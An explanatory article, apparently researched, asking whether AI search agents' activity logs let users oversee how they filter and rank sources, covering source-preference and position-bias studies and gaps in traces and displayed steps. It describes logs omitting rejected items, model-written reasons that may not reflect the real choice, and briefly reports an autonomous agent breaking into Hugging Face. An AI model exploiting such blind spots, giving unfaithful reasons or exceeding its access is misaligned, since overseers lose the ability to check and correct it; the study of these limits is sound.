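# Do visible activity logs give users oversight of how AI agents choose, filter and rank sources?

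## How a search agent works and what its activity log shows

A search agent is an AI system that sends queries to a search engine, reads the results, opens pages and returns an answer or a selection, with little step-by-step instruction from the person who asked. Developers build one by connecting a large language model to a search tool and sometimes to a web browser. People use search agents to compare products, choose hotels and collect research papers. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), twelve employees of a technology firm tried a web-browsing agent, and nine said they would use it to gather information for later review.

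Such an agent may work for some time while the user does something else, so its interface often shows an activity log, a record of the agent's steps that the user can read during or after the run. According to Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, the logs in current systems contain planned steps, descriptions of actions and the reasons for them, summaries of groups of actions, citations, and screenshots of the browser. The provider makes the log from the full trace, the complete machine record of the run's calls, inputs, results and messages. The open question is whether reading the log lets a user oversee which sources the agent uses, which it discards and which it puts first.

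### One request, step by step

Suppose a traveller asks for a hotel in Lisbon that meets four requirements: it costs at most €140 a night, is within ten minutes' walk of Santa Apolónia station, has step-free access and offers free cancellation.

The agent handles each request in a loop. The model reads the request, writes out its reasoning and then writes a command, such as a search. Software outside the model runs the command and adds the result to the text that the model reads next. The model keeps reasoning and issuing commands until it gives its answer. In *Source Preference in the Wild*, Song, Park and colleagues (2026) ran 12 language models in this kind of loop on 4,822 requests, 786 of them for accommodation. They described the settings in enough detail for a reader to follow a hotel request from start to finish.

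Some decisions in the loop take the form of commands. Separate software executes these commands, so it can also record them. Other decisions consist of the model weighing one item against another, which produces no event to record.

Before the run, the developer picks the model, the search service and the limits. The sample code in OpenAI's *Web search*, a page of documentation for developers, sets the model, its reasoning effort and the search mode in the same request as the question. Song and colleagues allowed ten results per search and five commands per request. Returning to the search page uses up a command, so an agent that must end with a selection can run at most two searches. The traveller controls only the wording of the request. A provider could publish these settings, but they are not steps of the run, so a list of steps would not normally include them.

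The model writes the query. Song and colleagues instructed their agents to reduce the request to a few keywords naming the type of item and its key attributes, instead of copying it whole. For the Lisbon hotel, the model might write "Lisbon hotel near Santa Apolónia step-free free cancellation", which omits the price limit. A log can show the query word for word, so a careful reader can notice the omission. But the model weighed which requirement to leave out, and no command corresponds to that decision.

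The search engine then selects and orders the pages it returns. In Song and colleagues' setup, each result had a title, a snippet (a short extract from the page) and a web address, and the agents saw the results in the search service's order. Accommodation searches returned 9.04 results on average, and the Lisbon search returns ten. Software can store the whole list, but where a hotel appears, or whether it appears at all, depends on the search company's ranking method, which neither the traveller nor the model can inspect.

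The model now reads ten titles and snippets. Most of the filtering, which means dropping retrieved items before the user sees them, happens at this step. One snippet gives a price of €180, and another has nothing about lifts or ramps. A third hotel seems to meet all four requirements, but its listing comes from a site that the model tends to pass over. Song and colleagues found that each of the 12 models they studied tended to pass over at least one site. The model drops all three hotels in the same way, by issuing no command about them.

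The model issues commands to open the results that look promising and to search a page for a phrase such as "free cancellation". OpenAI's developer documentation lists searching, opening a page and searching within a page as actions that its web-search tool reports. None of these three actions indicates that the model rejected a result. The agents in the experiment by Song and colleagues could not open pages, so they chose hotels based on the title, the address and the snippet text supplied by the search service.

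After each page the model either searches again or stops. A new search appears in the log as a command, while stopping shows up only as the end of the list. In the setup of Song and colleagues, agents could select only from the latest page of results, so searching again put every hotel on the earlier page out of reach. The researchers had made that rule and the model's command triggered it, but a reader could not tell from a log line such as "searching again" that ten hotels had just become unavailable.

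The model writes its answer last. If several hotels remain, it ranks them and cites the pages it used. The traveller sees the ranking and software can store it, but the comparison that produced it stays inside the model. Unless the traveller interrupted the run, their first decision since the original request is whether to accept the answer, question it or ask for another search.

### A mock activity log

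An activity log of this run might look like this. The hotels are invented.

```
14:02:05  Searching: "Lisbon hotel near Santa Apolónia step-free free cancellation"
14:02:07  Found 10 results
14:02:15  Opened: Hotel Miradouro Azul (booking site A)
14:02:24  Looked on page for: "free cancellation"
14:02:31  Opened: Pensão Laranjeira (booking site B)
14:02:44  Selected: Hotel Miradouro Azul. Meets all four requirements
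14:02:50  Wrote answer with 1 citation
```

The log records the selected hotel and the reason for choosing it, but has no entries for the nine rejections. It does show that the model opened the Pensão Laranjeira's page, so a reader can infer that this hotel was rejected, but not why. The other eight hotels appear only as part of the total of 10.

A fuller log could list the hotels the model rejected. The full trace contains the ten results, so removing the selected one leaves the nine rejected ones. In Song and colleagues' work, the model likewise gave the numbers of the results it wanted, and everything else on the page counted as not selected. This method recovers the names of the rejected hotels but not the reasons the model rejected them.

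A provider could also have the model write a reason for every rejection. But the same model would generate that reason, which would be a faithful explanation only if it matched what determined the choice. This also applies to the reason in the mock log, "Meets all four requirements". Suppose one of the eight unnamed hotels was cheaper and also met all four requirements, but was excluded because of the site that listed it. The logged reason would be true of the Miradouro Azul, but would not explain why the traveller is looking at that hotel instead of the cheaper one.

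Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues count this among the unsolved problems of reviewing an agent's work. They write that users may need to review things outside the agent's actions and stated justifications, such as sources it never investigated, information it looked for and did not find, and decisions that mattered but seemed too small to interrupt the user for.

### Four components of oversight

Seeing a record of an agent's steps is only part of overseeing them. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a report from the research institute Data & Society, divides oversight of AI agents into knowledge, observation, control and intervention. It draws on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that was testing how well agents carry out ordinary laboratory analyses.

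Knowledge is what users understand about an agent's capabilities, limits, controls and likely failures. The traveller in Lisbon would need to know, for instance, that a model may favour one booking site over another. Observation is the ability to see and interpret what the agent does, which for Passi and Singh includes its intermediate steps, assumptions and retrieved information as well as its final output. They use "control" to mean directing how the agent works, for example by limiting its tools and data or forbidding certain actions. A traveller with control over sources could tell the agent which sites to search and how much weight to give each. Intervention means stopping, correcting or undoing the work in time.

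Intervention depends on the other three. Passi and Singh write that a pause button does not help a user who cannot tell what the agent has done and when to pause it. The traveller could press pause at 14:02:31, just as the agent opens the second hotel, but would have no reason to unless they knew that the listing site can sway the choice. They would also have to see that a suitable hotel had just dropped out, which the log does not show. Even if they saw this, the agent might well make the same selection again after resuming unless they could change how it treats the site.

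A person can stop a machine without understanding it, which is very useful when the danger lies in the next action, such as a payment or a deleted file. In a hotel search, the more likely fault is a poor selection, and stopping the run doesn't improve it. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues make a similar point with an agent that picks museum tickets for the wrong day, where users have to find and define the error before they can take control and correct it.

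The builders of the agents that Passi and Singh observed concentrated on intervention, and at times on control, more than on the rest of the four components. This was partly because a confirmation prompt is easier to add than a usable account of what an agent has done. Passi and Singh think commercial incentives also contribute, because the market often rewards agents that complete tasks seamlessly over agents whose work users can inspect.

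Oversight also depends on when the person is involved. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) lists several stages, including setting the goal, approving a plan, monitoring the run and inspecting the finished product, and notes that the person has different information at each. A user who approves the plan "find hotels near the station, compare them, recommend one" cannot catch a mistake in an individual query. If an agent asks only after it has taken an irreversible action, the exchange is "notification rather than control". Dropping a hotel is reversible because the traveller can ask the agent to reconsider it, but a traveller who has never heard of the hotel will not ask.

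### Believing one has checked, checking, and finding the fault

People can check an agent's work, and feel that they have checked it well, without finding what is wrong. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) therefore measure separately whether people check, how well they feel they have checked, and whether they find the problem. The definitions come from an experiment in which 36 people completed programming tasks with a coding agent whose output sometimes contained a planted defect.

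| | Definition | Measure in the coding experiment | Equivalent in the hotel search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived oversight | How carefully and successfully users believe they have evaluated the agent's work | Users' ratings, from 1 to 5, of their confidence and thoroughness | The traveller feels sure that the agent compared the hotels properly |
| Behavioural oversight | Observable actions by which users seek or evaluate evidence beyond the agent's first output | Inspecting code, rereading the requirements, running tests, questioning the agent | The traveller reads the log, follows the citation or looks up another hotel |
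| Effective oversight | Whether the users' evaluation finds and corrects the fault | Defect resolved or unresolved | The traveller discovers the cheaper suitable hotel and has the answer changed |

Participants in the programming task were often highly confident while missing silent defects, which are faults that no failed check reveals. They readily noticed that something was wrong when a check visibly failed. A hotel search may differ from programming in many ways, but a skewed selection of sources is also a silent defect, because the hotel exists, the link works and the four requirements hold. Researchers call it overreliance when a traveller accepts a wrong answer on that basis.

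Effective oversight is the hardest of the three to measure outside a laboratory. Dissanayake and colleagues could score it because they had planted the defects themselves. A company that offers a search agent can count how often users open the log and ask how satisfied they are, but it has no ready list of the hotels its agent wrongly left out.

### The promise of control and the case for logs

OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025), the launch announcement for an agent that browses the web and works on its own virtual computer, promised users that "you're always in control". The agent would ask permission before consequential actions, such as a purchase, and the user could interrupt it, take over the browser or stop the task at any point. On-screen narration would show "exactly what ChatGPT is doing". OpenAI has since marked the announcement as outdated, but its claim is still useful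 to test because it links a visible record to a promise of control.

In Passi and Singh's terms, the narration offers observation, and the buttons for stopping and taking over offer intervention. Users also have some control, since OpenAI said they could clarify their instructions or change the task during a run. The same announcement says the agent will "filter results" for the user. The agent asks permission before making a purchase but not before leaving nine hotels out of an answer. Oversight of how it chooses sources therefore depends on what users can learn from the narration and what they can then change. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) is much more pessimistic about agents in general, arguing that the current ways of developing and deploying them are detrimental to effective human oversight.

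The simplest use of a log is to reveal obvious errors. If the first line of the mock log read "Porto hotel near São Bento station", the traveller could spot the mistake without training and stop the run within seconds instead of waiting for a useless answer. Logs also help people who have looked away catch up. In the trial by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, four of the twelve participants valued the summaries and the record of steps when they came back to a running task, and one of the four liked the screenshots as a quick way to review the key points of recent activity.

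The best example comes from the biology laboratory, where one task required agents to compare the walking speed of fruit flies with a small LED light on and off. The laboratory normally averages the speeds for each fly and then averages across the flies. Passi and Singh recount that one agent produced an output file whose values fell within the researchers' tolerance, so anyone who checked only the output would have passed it. When the team reviewed the run, they found that the agent had used a single, heavily labelled fly as a proxy for the whole group, and that fly's speeds happened to be close to the group's true mean. The lead researcher called the result "numerically right but methodologically wrong".

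This is strong evidence that reviewing a run can expose a fault that isn't visible in the result, and a badly chosen hotel that meets all the requirements looks like a similar fault. But the conditions were favourable, because the reviewers evaluated agents for a living, knew the correct method, and had outputs, traces and logs to work from, which is much more than seven lines on a screen. The fault was also a computation the agent had run on one fly's data, which left a record, whereas with the Lisbon hotels it would be something the agent did not do.

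Another reason to keep logs is debugging. For *So There's a Catch-22 Here*, Naik, Passi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 13 employees of a large technology organisation who both build and use systems of several cooperating agents. After an unexpected result, one participant's most basic questions were "what information did they fetch and why", followed by how the agents had picked their tools. Another wanted to know at every moment what an agent had in its context, because corruption could enter there. Several thought this level of detail suited developers, and one of them expected high-level summaries to serve ordinary users better. The interviews show what builders want from a log, but they did not test whether logs provide it. A developer can still cope with a log's gaps much better than the traveller can, because a developer can open the full trace, change one input and run the agent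 again.

Finally, citations let users check a claim without relying on the agent's account of it. The traveller can follow the link to the Hotel Miradouro Azul and read the cancellation terms. If free cancellation ends a month before arrival, the traveller has found a real problem with the recommendation in under a minute. The traveller can check only the hotel in the answer this way, because no other hotel has a link.

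## Which sources agents favour, and how this is measured

A source preference is an agent's tendency to pick items from one site or publisher over equally suitable items from another. An example would be an agent dropping the cheaper Lisbon hotel because of the site that listed it. This is hard to measure because websites differ in what they offer. If an agent often picks hotels from Booking.com, the hotels listed there may fit the requests better, or the search service may place them nearer the top. A fair test has to vary the source while keeping the item's quality and its place in the list constant.

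### The same content under different names

To hold quality constant, Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026), in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, generated pairs of news stories that had the same meaning but different wording. They labelled each story with the name of a news outlet and asked a model which one showed higher journalistic standards. They ran similar comparisons with research papers labelled with the names of journals and conferences, and with products labelled with the names of online shops. They compared every pair of sources equally often, so they could rank the sources by the share of comparisons each one won. A model that judged only the content would choose each source in about half of its comparisons.

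Khan and colleagues tested 12 models from six providers and found that several had strong preferences among sources. The larger models generally had stronger preferences than the smaller ones, and where preferences were strong, different models ranked the sources in much the same order. The researchers suggest that this agreement may come from training on much of the same web text.

The preferences also varied by subject. When the researchers asked for seminar readings, models chose a health paper attributed to the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time, but a computer vision paper attributed to it only 19% of the time. Models chose the electronics retailer BestBuy in 97% of its comparisons for electronics and 51% for groceries. These results suggest that models have some information about which subjects each source is strong in, because a model that knew only which names are famous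 would favour them in every subject.

Other patterns are harder to defend. GPT-4.1-Nano preferred Associated Press Fact Check in 80% of comparisons when the source appeared under its name, but in only 53% when it appeared as @apfactcheck, its handle on X. Models also often responded differently to an outlet's age than to the equivalent founding year.

Khan and colleagues then used real news from AllSides, a website that collects coverage of the same event from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets. For each of 3,855 events, a model read one article of each kind, chose one and explained its choice. The researchers balanced the order of the articles. They showed the outlets' names in one condition, removed them in another, and swapped them between articles in three more.

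Showing outlet names changed the models' choices substantially, mostly in favour of left-leaning and centrist outlets. Models still selected a right-leaning article when it carried the name of a left-leaning or centrist outlet. Much of the effect came from the outlet's name, but someone who saw only the final selections might conclude that the models were rejecting conservative arguments. The smaller models in several families chose more evenly among left, centre and right.

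These results are limited by the models tested, which are small or dated. The ten whose size is public have between 1.2 and 14.7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and the other two are GPT-4.1-Mini and GPT-4.1-Nano, from April 2025. The controlled tests also forced a choice between texts with the same meaning, where a source's name can decide the outcome even if the model gives it very little weight. They show that a preference exists, but not whether it would still decide the choice between two hotels that really differed. When asked directly, models often ranked sources in ways that poorly predicted their choices, so the researchers had to infer preferences from behaviour.

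### Matching real search results

Song and colleagues let agents search the live web, where each source supplies its own items. Their 12 models include newer ones such as GPT-5.6-Luna, Gemini-3.7-Flash and DeepSeek-v4-Flash, which are lighter than their makers' flagships, and older open models such as Llama-3.1-8B. The study used 786 requests for accommodation, 1,500 for shopping and 2,536 for scholarly papers. The accommodation requests are less varied than their number suggests, because the researchers took 214 from an existing collection and made the other 572 by changing the location in some of those.

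To make the comparison fair, the researchers first split each request into requirements that a reader could check. A separate language model then judged whether each search result met each requirement, using only the title and snippet, with site names removed. Human annotators who checked 850 results agreed with the model's judgments on 85% to 89% of the requirements, about as often as they agreed with each other.

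Two results from different sources formed a matched pair if they met exactly the same requirements in the same request. In the Lisbon search, two hotels near the station with step-free access would match if both snippets also left out the cancellation terms. Two hotels that met the same number of requirements, but not the same ones, would not match.

Position came next. The researchers showed each list to the agent repeatedly, moving every item down one place each time and the last item to the top, until every item had occupied every position once. A list of ten results therefore took ten runs. Here is an invented example with only three hotels, where A and B are a matched pair from different sites and the agent may select more than one hotel:

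| Run | First place | Second place | Third place | Agent selects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C | A |
| 2 | C | A | B | A and B |
| 3 | B | C | A | A |

The method compares A and B at each position. In first position, the agent selected A (run 1) but not B (run 3), which counts as +1 for A. In second position, it again selected A (run 2) but not B (run 1), for another +1. In third position, it selected both A (run 3) and B (run 2), which counts as 0. The average is two thirds, so the agent selected A about 67 percentage points more often than B when they appeared in the same positions.

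### The preference score

To turn these differences into a rating β for each source *s*, Song and colleagues used a Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method that estimates the strength of competitors from the results of their pairwise contests. The method estimates all the ratings together, so each one takes into account the strength of the source's opponents. A simple average of the differences would overrate a site whose hotels mostly competed with hotels from unpopular sites.

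The version they used also allows for ties, which are common because an agent often selects both items or neither. For an item from source *i* and one from source *j*, the three possible outcomes have probabilities proportional to these quantities:

- only the item from *i* is selected: exp(β_i)
- only the item from *j* is selected: exp(β_j)
- both or neither: ν exp((β_i + β_j)/2)

The number ν sets how common ties are. The researchers fitted the ratings and ν to the observed comparisons, separately for each agent model and domain. Only differences between ratings matter, so they shifted the scale so that the average rating is zero.

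The preference score τ (tau) turns a rating into something easier to read. It is the probability that the agent selects only the source's item, minus the probability that it selects only the average source's item. Putting β = 0 for the average source gives

τ = (exp(β) − 1) / (exp(β) + 1 + ν exp(β/2))

If an invented booking site has β = 0.6 and ν is 2, the denominator is exp(0.6) + 1 + 2 × exp(0.3), or about 1.82 + 1 + 2 × 1.35 = 5.52. The agent selects only this site's hotel in 1.82/5.52, or 33%, of comparisons and only the average site's hotel in 1/5.52, or 18%. The remaining 49% are ties. The score is 0.82/5.52, or about 0.15, so the agent selects this site's hotels about 15 percentage points more often than equally suitable hotels from an average site. With no ties (ν = 0), the same rating would give a score of 0.29, so converting a rating into a selection rate requires knowing how often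 comparisons end in ties.

Song and colleagues called a source preferred (here, favoured) if its rating was reliably above zero and dispreferred (here, disfavoured) if it was reliably below. To test reliability, they resampled the requests 10,000 times and refitted the ratings each time. The remaining sources count as neutral, which means only that the evidence was too weak to show a preference in either direction. For accommodation, GPT-5.6-Luna had 4 favoured sites, 8 disfavoured ones and 197 neutral ones, many of which appeared too rarely to reveal a preference.

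Giving each source a single score is also a simplification. Across pairs of sources, the fitted model's predictions correlate with the observed results at between 0.54 and 0.76. The score therefore summarises a source's average performance fairly well, but only roughly predicts how a source such as Booking.com would do against a particular rival.

### Which sites win

All 12 models favoured some sources and disfavoured others in all three domains. For the four most frequent sources in each domain, 110 of the 144 combinations of model and source showed a reliable preference. The median score was +15 points for favoured sources and −18 for disfavoured ones. The table gives the lowest and highest scores across the 12 models for some of these sources.

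| Source | Domain | Range of preference scores (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Booking.com | Accommodation | +6 to +21 |
| Expedia | Accommodation | −21 to −3 |
| Facebook | Accommodation | −52 to −19 |
| Walmart | Shopping | +11 to +25 |
| eBay | Shopping | −18 to +23 |
| arXiv (research papers) | Scholarly search | +16 to +34 |
| Medium (blog posts) | Scholarly search | −26 to −5 |

The contrast between Booking.com and Expedia matters most to the Lisbon traveller, because both are hotel booking sites. Ten of the 12 models favoured Booking.com, while none favoured Expedia and half disfavoured it. The models largely agree, so the traveller could not avoid this pattern by switching agents. They disagree about eBay, which five models favoured and GPT-5.4-nano disfavoured. Within the Qwen and Llama families, newer models had stronger preferences than older ones, so the effect is unlikely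 to be a leftover from early models that will fade by itself.

The scores for Facebook need more careful interpretation. A Facebook post and a booking page may mention the same facilities, but the traveller can reserve a room only on the booking page. Matching on stated requirements doesn't remove that difference, which could give an agent a good reason to treat the two pages differently.

### When the better item comes from a disfavoured source

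An agent's preference between equally suitable hotels matters little to the traveller. To test whether such preferences also lead agents to choose worse items, Song and colleagues paired items that met the same requirements except for one, which only the better item met. They counted an inversion when the agent selected only the worse item, and excluded comparisons in which it selected both or neither.

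One Lisbon hotel might meet all four requirements while another meets three because it lacks free cancellation. When the worse item came from a favoured source and the better one from a disfavoured source, the agents selected the worse item a median of 68% of the time. When the sources were swapped, they selected it only 2% of the time. When both sources were neutral, they selected it 19% of the time.

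The neutral figure is the right baseline because it shows how often agents pick the worse item when they have no known preference between the sources. Some of these cases may also be mistakes by the judge about which requirements an item met. The rise from 19% to 68% is much too large to be explained by ordinary carelessness, and it appeared in almost every combination of model and domain that the researchers could measure. The higher figure varied by domain. For Gemini-3.7-Flash, it was 48% in scholarly search and 97% in shopping, though the shopping result was based on just 39 comparisons.

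In comparisons with an item from a neutral source, most models in each domain made more inversions when the other item was a better one from a disfavoured source than when it was a worse one from a favoured source. For GPT-5.6-Luna in shopping, the rates were 78% and 30%. Good items on the sites an agent avoids are therefore at greater risk, and they are also the least likely to appear in an activity log. A user worried about source preference might look first at the sites the agent promotes.

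These percentages apply only to a particular kind of pair and leave out every comparison in which the agent selected both items or neither, so they do not mean that agents give travellers the wrong hotel two thirds of the time. They also don't prove that the site's name caused the choice. Hotels on a disfavoured site may share another trait, such as short or badly written snippets, that could explain both the site's low rating and the inversions.

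### Testing the name itself

Song and colleagues ran two experiments to separate the effect of a site's name from that of the rest of its listing. In the first, they replayed saved searches to 11 of the models, leaving out Gemini because of the cost. They removed the web addresses and replaced site names in the text with "the website". Then they restored the addresses, and finally the names.

Favoured sources scored 5.8 points higher on average in the original results than in the fully masked version, and disfavoured sources scored 5.9 points lower. In nine of the 11 models, the web address alone produced more than 80% of this increase in the gap between favoured and disfavoured sources. A link to Booking.com can therefore produce most of the effect even if the hotel's description doesn't mention the site. Masking weakened the preferences but did not remove them, so other features of the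 listings, or traces by which a model can still recognise a site, probably contribute too.

The second experiment is the stronger test because it changes an item's source but not the item itself. The researchers took matched pairs of items, one from a favoured source and one from a disfavoured source, masked the names in the text, and had the agent choose between the two. They showed each pair with the correct addresses and with the addresses swapped, in both orders, so each item appeared once in each position under each address. If only content or only position mattered, the agent would choose favoured and disfavoured addresses equally often.

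Favoured addresses won more often for every model in every domain. The gap ranged from 19 to 65 percentage points in shopping, from 9 to 21 in scholarly search and from 2.5 to 24 in accommodation. When GPT-5.6-Luna chose hotels, the gap was 20 points, meaning an item won about 60% of its contests with a favoured address and 40% with a disfavoured one. The accommodation results are the weakest because, for three of the 12 models, the gap was too small or rested on too few pairs to rule out chance.

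The relabelling experiment shows that the address itself changes the choice. But a forced choice between two matched items makes such an effect easier to find, as it did in the tests by Khan and colleagues. The experiment by Song and colleagues is more convincing because they also found the preference in ordinary searches, where the agents could select any number of results.

### How a source becomes a shortcut

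Song and colleagues suspected that a model could learn to favour a site without being programmed to, through training that rewards only good choices. If the better product often comes from the same shop, the model can use the shop's name as an easy clue to quality, and it may keep doing so when the name no longer helps.

They tested this with invented shops, such as Kelto and its rival Varnis, so that the models could have no existing preference for any of them. They trained three small models (Qwen3.5-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Tulu-3-8B) with direct preference optimisation. This common method uses pairs of responses to a prompt, one marked as better, and adjusts the model's parameters to make the better one more likely. Here the responses were choices between two products, and the better product always met exactly one more requirement than the other. The shop did not affect which product counted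 as better.

Each model trained on 5,000 pairs under three separate conditions, in which Kelto's name was on the better product in 50%, 80% or 20% of the pairs. The researchers then tested the models on products that met the same requirements, switching the names between the products. They repeated the procedure with two other pairs of invented shops.

The models chose the target shop in 49% to 51% of tests, both before training and after balanced training. They chose it in 70% to 75% of tests when its name had been on the better product 80% of the time during training, and in 25% to 29% when its name had been on the better product only 20% of the time. The models had learned to favour or avoid a name from a pattern that nobody had asked them to learn.

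The same method changed an existing preference. Before training, the three models chose Amazon over eBay, Etsy or AliExpress in 54% to 63% of tests with equally suitable products. Balanced training brought this close to 50%. When Amazon's name was on the better product in 80% of the training pairs, the models chose it in 78% to 83% of tests. When its name was on the better product in 20% of the pairs, they chose it in 18% to 25% of tests. Developers who can balance their training data may therefore be able to reduce a preference, but the traveller cannot do this.

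The experiment shows one way a source preference can arise, but not how Booking.com came to be favoured, because the researchers could not inspect the commercial models' training data. Khan and colleagues tested whether a simpler factor could explain how models rank news outlets. They searched ten collections of training text for each outlet's name alongside the phrase "journalistic standards", and found that frequency did not account for the rankings. Fox News appeared often but ranked low, while CNN and the BBC appeared less often and ranked high. They also found markedly different preferences in two models built from the same Llama base model, so later stages of training matter too.

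### Position in the list

An agent can also favour an item because of where it appears. Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, built a mock online shop that displayed eight products in two rows of four. They randomised the products' positions and also varied their prices, ratings, review counts and promotional labels. This let them estimate the effect of position separately from the appeal of each product.

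Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash all favoured the top row, but they favoured different columns. GPT-4.1 strongly favoured the first column, Claude Sonnet 4 the middle two and Gemini 2.5 Flash the two on the right. A product that Claude Sonnet 4 chose 4.5% of the time in the bottom right corner was about five times as likely to be chosen in the second or third column of the top row. Moving up a row offset roughly a doubling of the product's price for Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, but a price increase of only about 17% for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

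The agents still favoured certain positions when the researchers gave them a plain text list without pictures, so the page layout was not the cause. In that list, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 favoured the first item and Gemini 2.5 Flash the third. An update could also reverse the preference, as when Gemini 2.5 Flash went from favouring the bottom row in its preview version to favouring the top row in its official release.

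Those three models date from 2025, and later evidence on position is mixed. *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?* (2026) reports that a position cue lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by 8 points in one task but changed Gemini-3-pro's by only 1 or 2 points in two tasks. Claims of popularity such as "Sold 50k+ units" lowered accuracy much more in the same tests, by 18.5 to 24.5 points in online shopping. In an experiment on choosing songs, *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) found low position bias in most language models and higher bias in humans, so an agent might treat the tenth hotel on a list more fairly than the traveller would.

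Averaging can also mask position bias. In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) found that seven models choosing between two products picked the first one too often. If each product appears first equally often, an agent that always picks the first will choose each product exactly half the time. It will seem indifferent between them, although it never compared them. Balancing the order keeps position from favouring one source over another, but researchers still have to report the effect of position separately.

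The same experiments show that selection rates can hide large differences in how strongly an agent favours something. Buecheler and colleagues added a sales phrase to one of two matched products. At equal prices, six types of phrase each won at least 95% of trials. They then raised the price of the product with the phrase until the agent chose it only half the time. The increase needed ranged from 1.6% to 21.4% of the product's price, depending on the type of phrase. They did not measure shop names this way, but the same limitation applies. If two booking sites each win nearly every comparison, an agent might still give up one for a discount of €2 a night and the other only for €30.

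### Reputation or bias

People often have sensible reasons to rely on a source's reputation. A doctor may read a medical journal before a blog because the journal is edited and peer reviewed, and a traveller may trust a booking site because it has honoured past cancellations. Khan and colleagues deliberately take no position on whether the preferences they measured are desirable. They note that such preferences could help users find good sources in some settings and distort their view of what is available in others.

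Song and colleagues provide some evidence that the preferences follow quality. Among the 20 most frequent sources for each model, those whose items met more requirements on average tended to have higher preference scores. The correlation was 0.78 in shopping, 0.68 in scholarly search and 0.60 in accommodation. The agents had only the search listings to go on, so if two snippets look equally good, favouring the site whose hotels usually fit the request better is a reasonable guess about what the snippets leave out.

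The guess is harder to justify when the agent has direct evidence about the hotel. If a traveller asks for free cancellation and the listing shows whether the hotel offers it, the site's general record should count for little. The inversions are troubling because the agents often passed over an item whose listing showed that it met an additional requirement. The traveller in Lisbon asked for free cancellation and did not mention the site's reliability, though a reliable booking site may matter more to some travellers.

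One experiment by Song and colleagues offers a way to tell the two apart. They noticed that agents sometimes used a shop's reputation to guess a missing price. In one case, two listings for children's clothing gave no price, and the agent chose the one from Walmart because of "typical Walmart pricing". The researchers then added the same suitable price to both products in such pairs. If the agents had favoured a shop only because they expected it to be cheap, the preference should have disappeared.

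When the listings included the price, the preference for the favoured shop fell in all five models tested, but by very different amounts. Tulu-3-8B's rate of choosing that shop's product fell from 88% to 59%, so most of its preference had been a guess about price. Qwen3.5-27B's rate fell only from 96% to 94%. Qwen might still have been using the shop to infer something about delivery or returns, which the listings also left out, and Buecheler and colleagues showed that a rate so close to 100% can conceal a real weakening. Even so, Qwen's preference looks more like a habit than an inference, because it hardly changed when the model was given the price.

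The training experiment adds another reason for doubt. Kelto's name was a useful clue while its products were usually better, but the models still favoured Kelto in tests where the name carried no information. A real site's reputation can also go out of date. If a disfavoured booking site improved its listings, an agent trained on older data might keep passing over them. Song and colleagues warn that the preference could grow stronger if such choices feed back into training.

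There may be no agreed standard for judging news sources. Readers disagree about which outlets deserve trust, so an agent that ranks centrist and left-leaning outlets above right-leaning ones will seem well informed to some users and biased to others. The Lisbon traveller faces a milder version of this disagreement. Someone who had a bad experience with Booking.com would weigh it differently from the 10 models that favour it, but can correct for the models' preference only if they know it affected the choice.

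## What an activity log records and leaves out

A traveller can correct for an agent's preference among booking sites only after learning that the preference affected the choice, and the activity log is the obvious place to look. Up to four layers of records separate what the agent did from what the traveller reads. The full trace is the machine record of the run. The provider selects which steps from the trace to display. The model gives reasons in its own words alongside those steps, then writes a closing report on what it did and found.

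| Layer | Who or what produces it | What can go missing or change | Lisbon example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full trace | Software that runs the model's commands | Unsaved reasoning, expired or lost records | Ten results with titles and snippets |
| Displayed steps | The provider's interface | Names collapsed into counts, display errors | "Found 10 results" |
| Stated reasons | The model | The consideration that decided the choice | "Meets all four requirements" |
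| Closing report | The model | Most of the actions, or the difference between plan and run | The recommendation of the Miradouro Azul |

### The full trace

The full trace is the strongest evidence of what happened, because software, not the model, writes an entry whenever it runs a command. The trace can still have gaps. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, saves a transcript of each session on the user's computer. Boris Cherny, who works on Claude Code, wrote on Hacker News that by default these transcripts leave out the model's raw thinking, the text it generates before it acts. He was replying to someone who claimed that the model had begun to think less, and he suggested that the missing text had probably affected that person's analysis.

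Records also expire. Claude Code deletes session data after 30 days unless the user changes a setting, according to *Claude Code Practical Guide 5*, a post on a personal blog. Bugs can lose information too. In February, Anthropic (2026) announced in the Claude Code changelog that it had fixed a bug that silently discarded the output of some commands on Windows.

In July 2026, an autonomous agent broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and took roughly 17,600 actions over five days. Someone reading one action a minute without a break would need twelve days to read them all. Brian Kuan, who develops logging software, notes in Help Net Security's *Halo-record* that Hugging Face says it could retrieve only some of the agent's logs.

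A complete trace of a search agent would have to contain the titles and snippets as the model received them. Hotel prices change often, so a list of web addresses would not let the traveller reconstruct that text.

### The displayed steps

OpenAI's help page *Deep research in ChatGPT* describes an agent that searches the web and writes a long report with citations. The user can read and edit a proposed plan before the run, and can follow the agent's progress and interrupt it during the run. The finished report comes with a "sources used" section and an activity history of how the research progressed. OpenAI keeps the results as long as it keeps the conversation, and deleting the chat deletes them too.

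The traveller should learn more from this record than from the seven lines of the mock log, but it still centres on what the agent used. The help page mentions no list of pages that the agent found and rejected, so a "sources used" section would show the booking site the agent chose but not necessarily one it rejected. The page doesn't specify whether the history includes the exact queries or any of the model's reasoning. OpenAI also makes deep research activity available through a programming interface for compliance checks, which is more useful to an employer than to a traveller.

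Popular Science's *How to use ChatGPT as a personal AI research assistant* found that Deep Research in Google's Gemini displayed its sources more prominently than ChatGPT's version did, but showed its "thought" processes less clearly. The comparison is undated and may no longer hold, because companies often redesign these interfaces.

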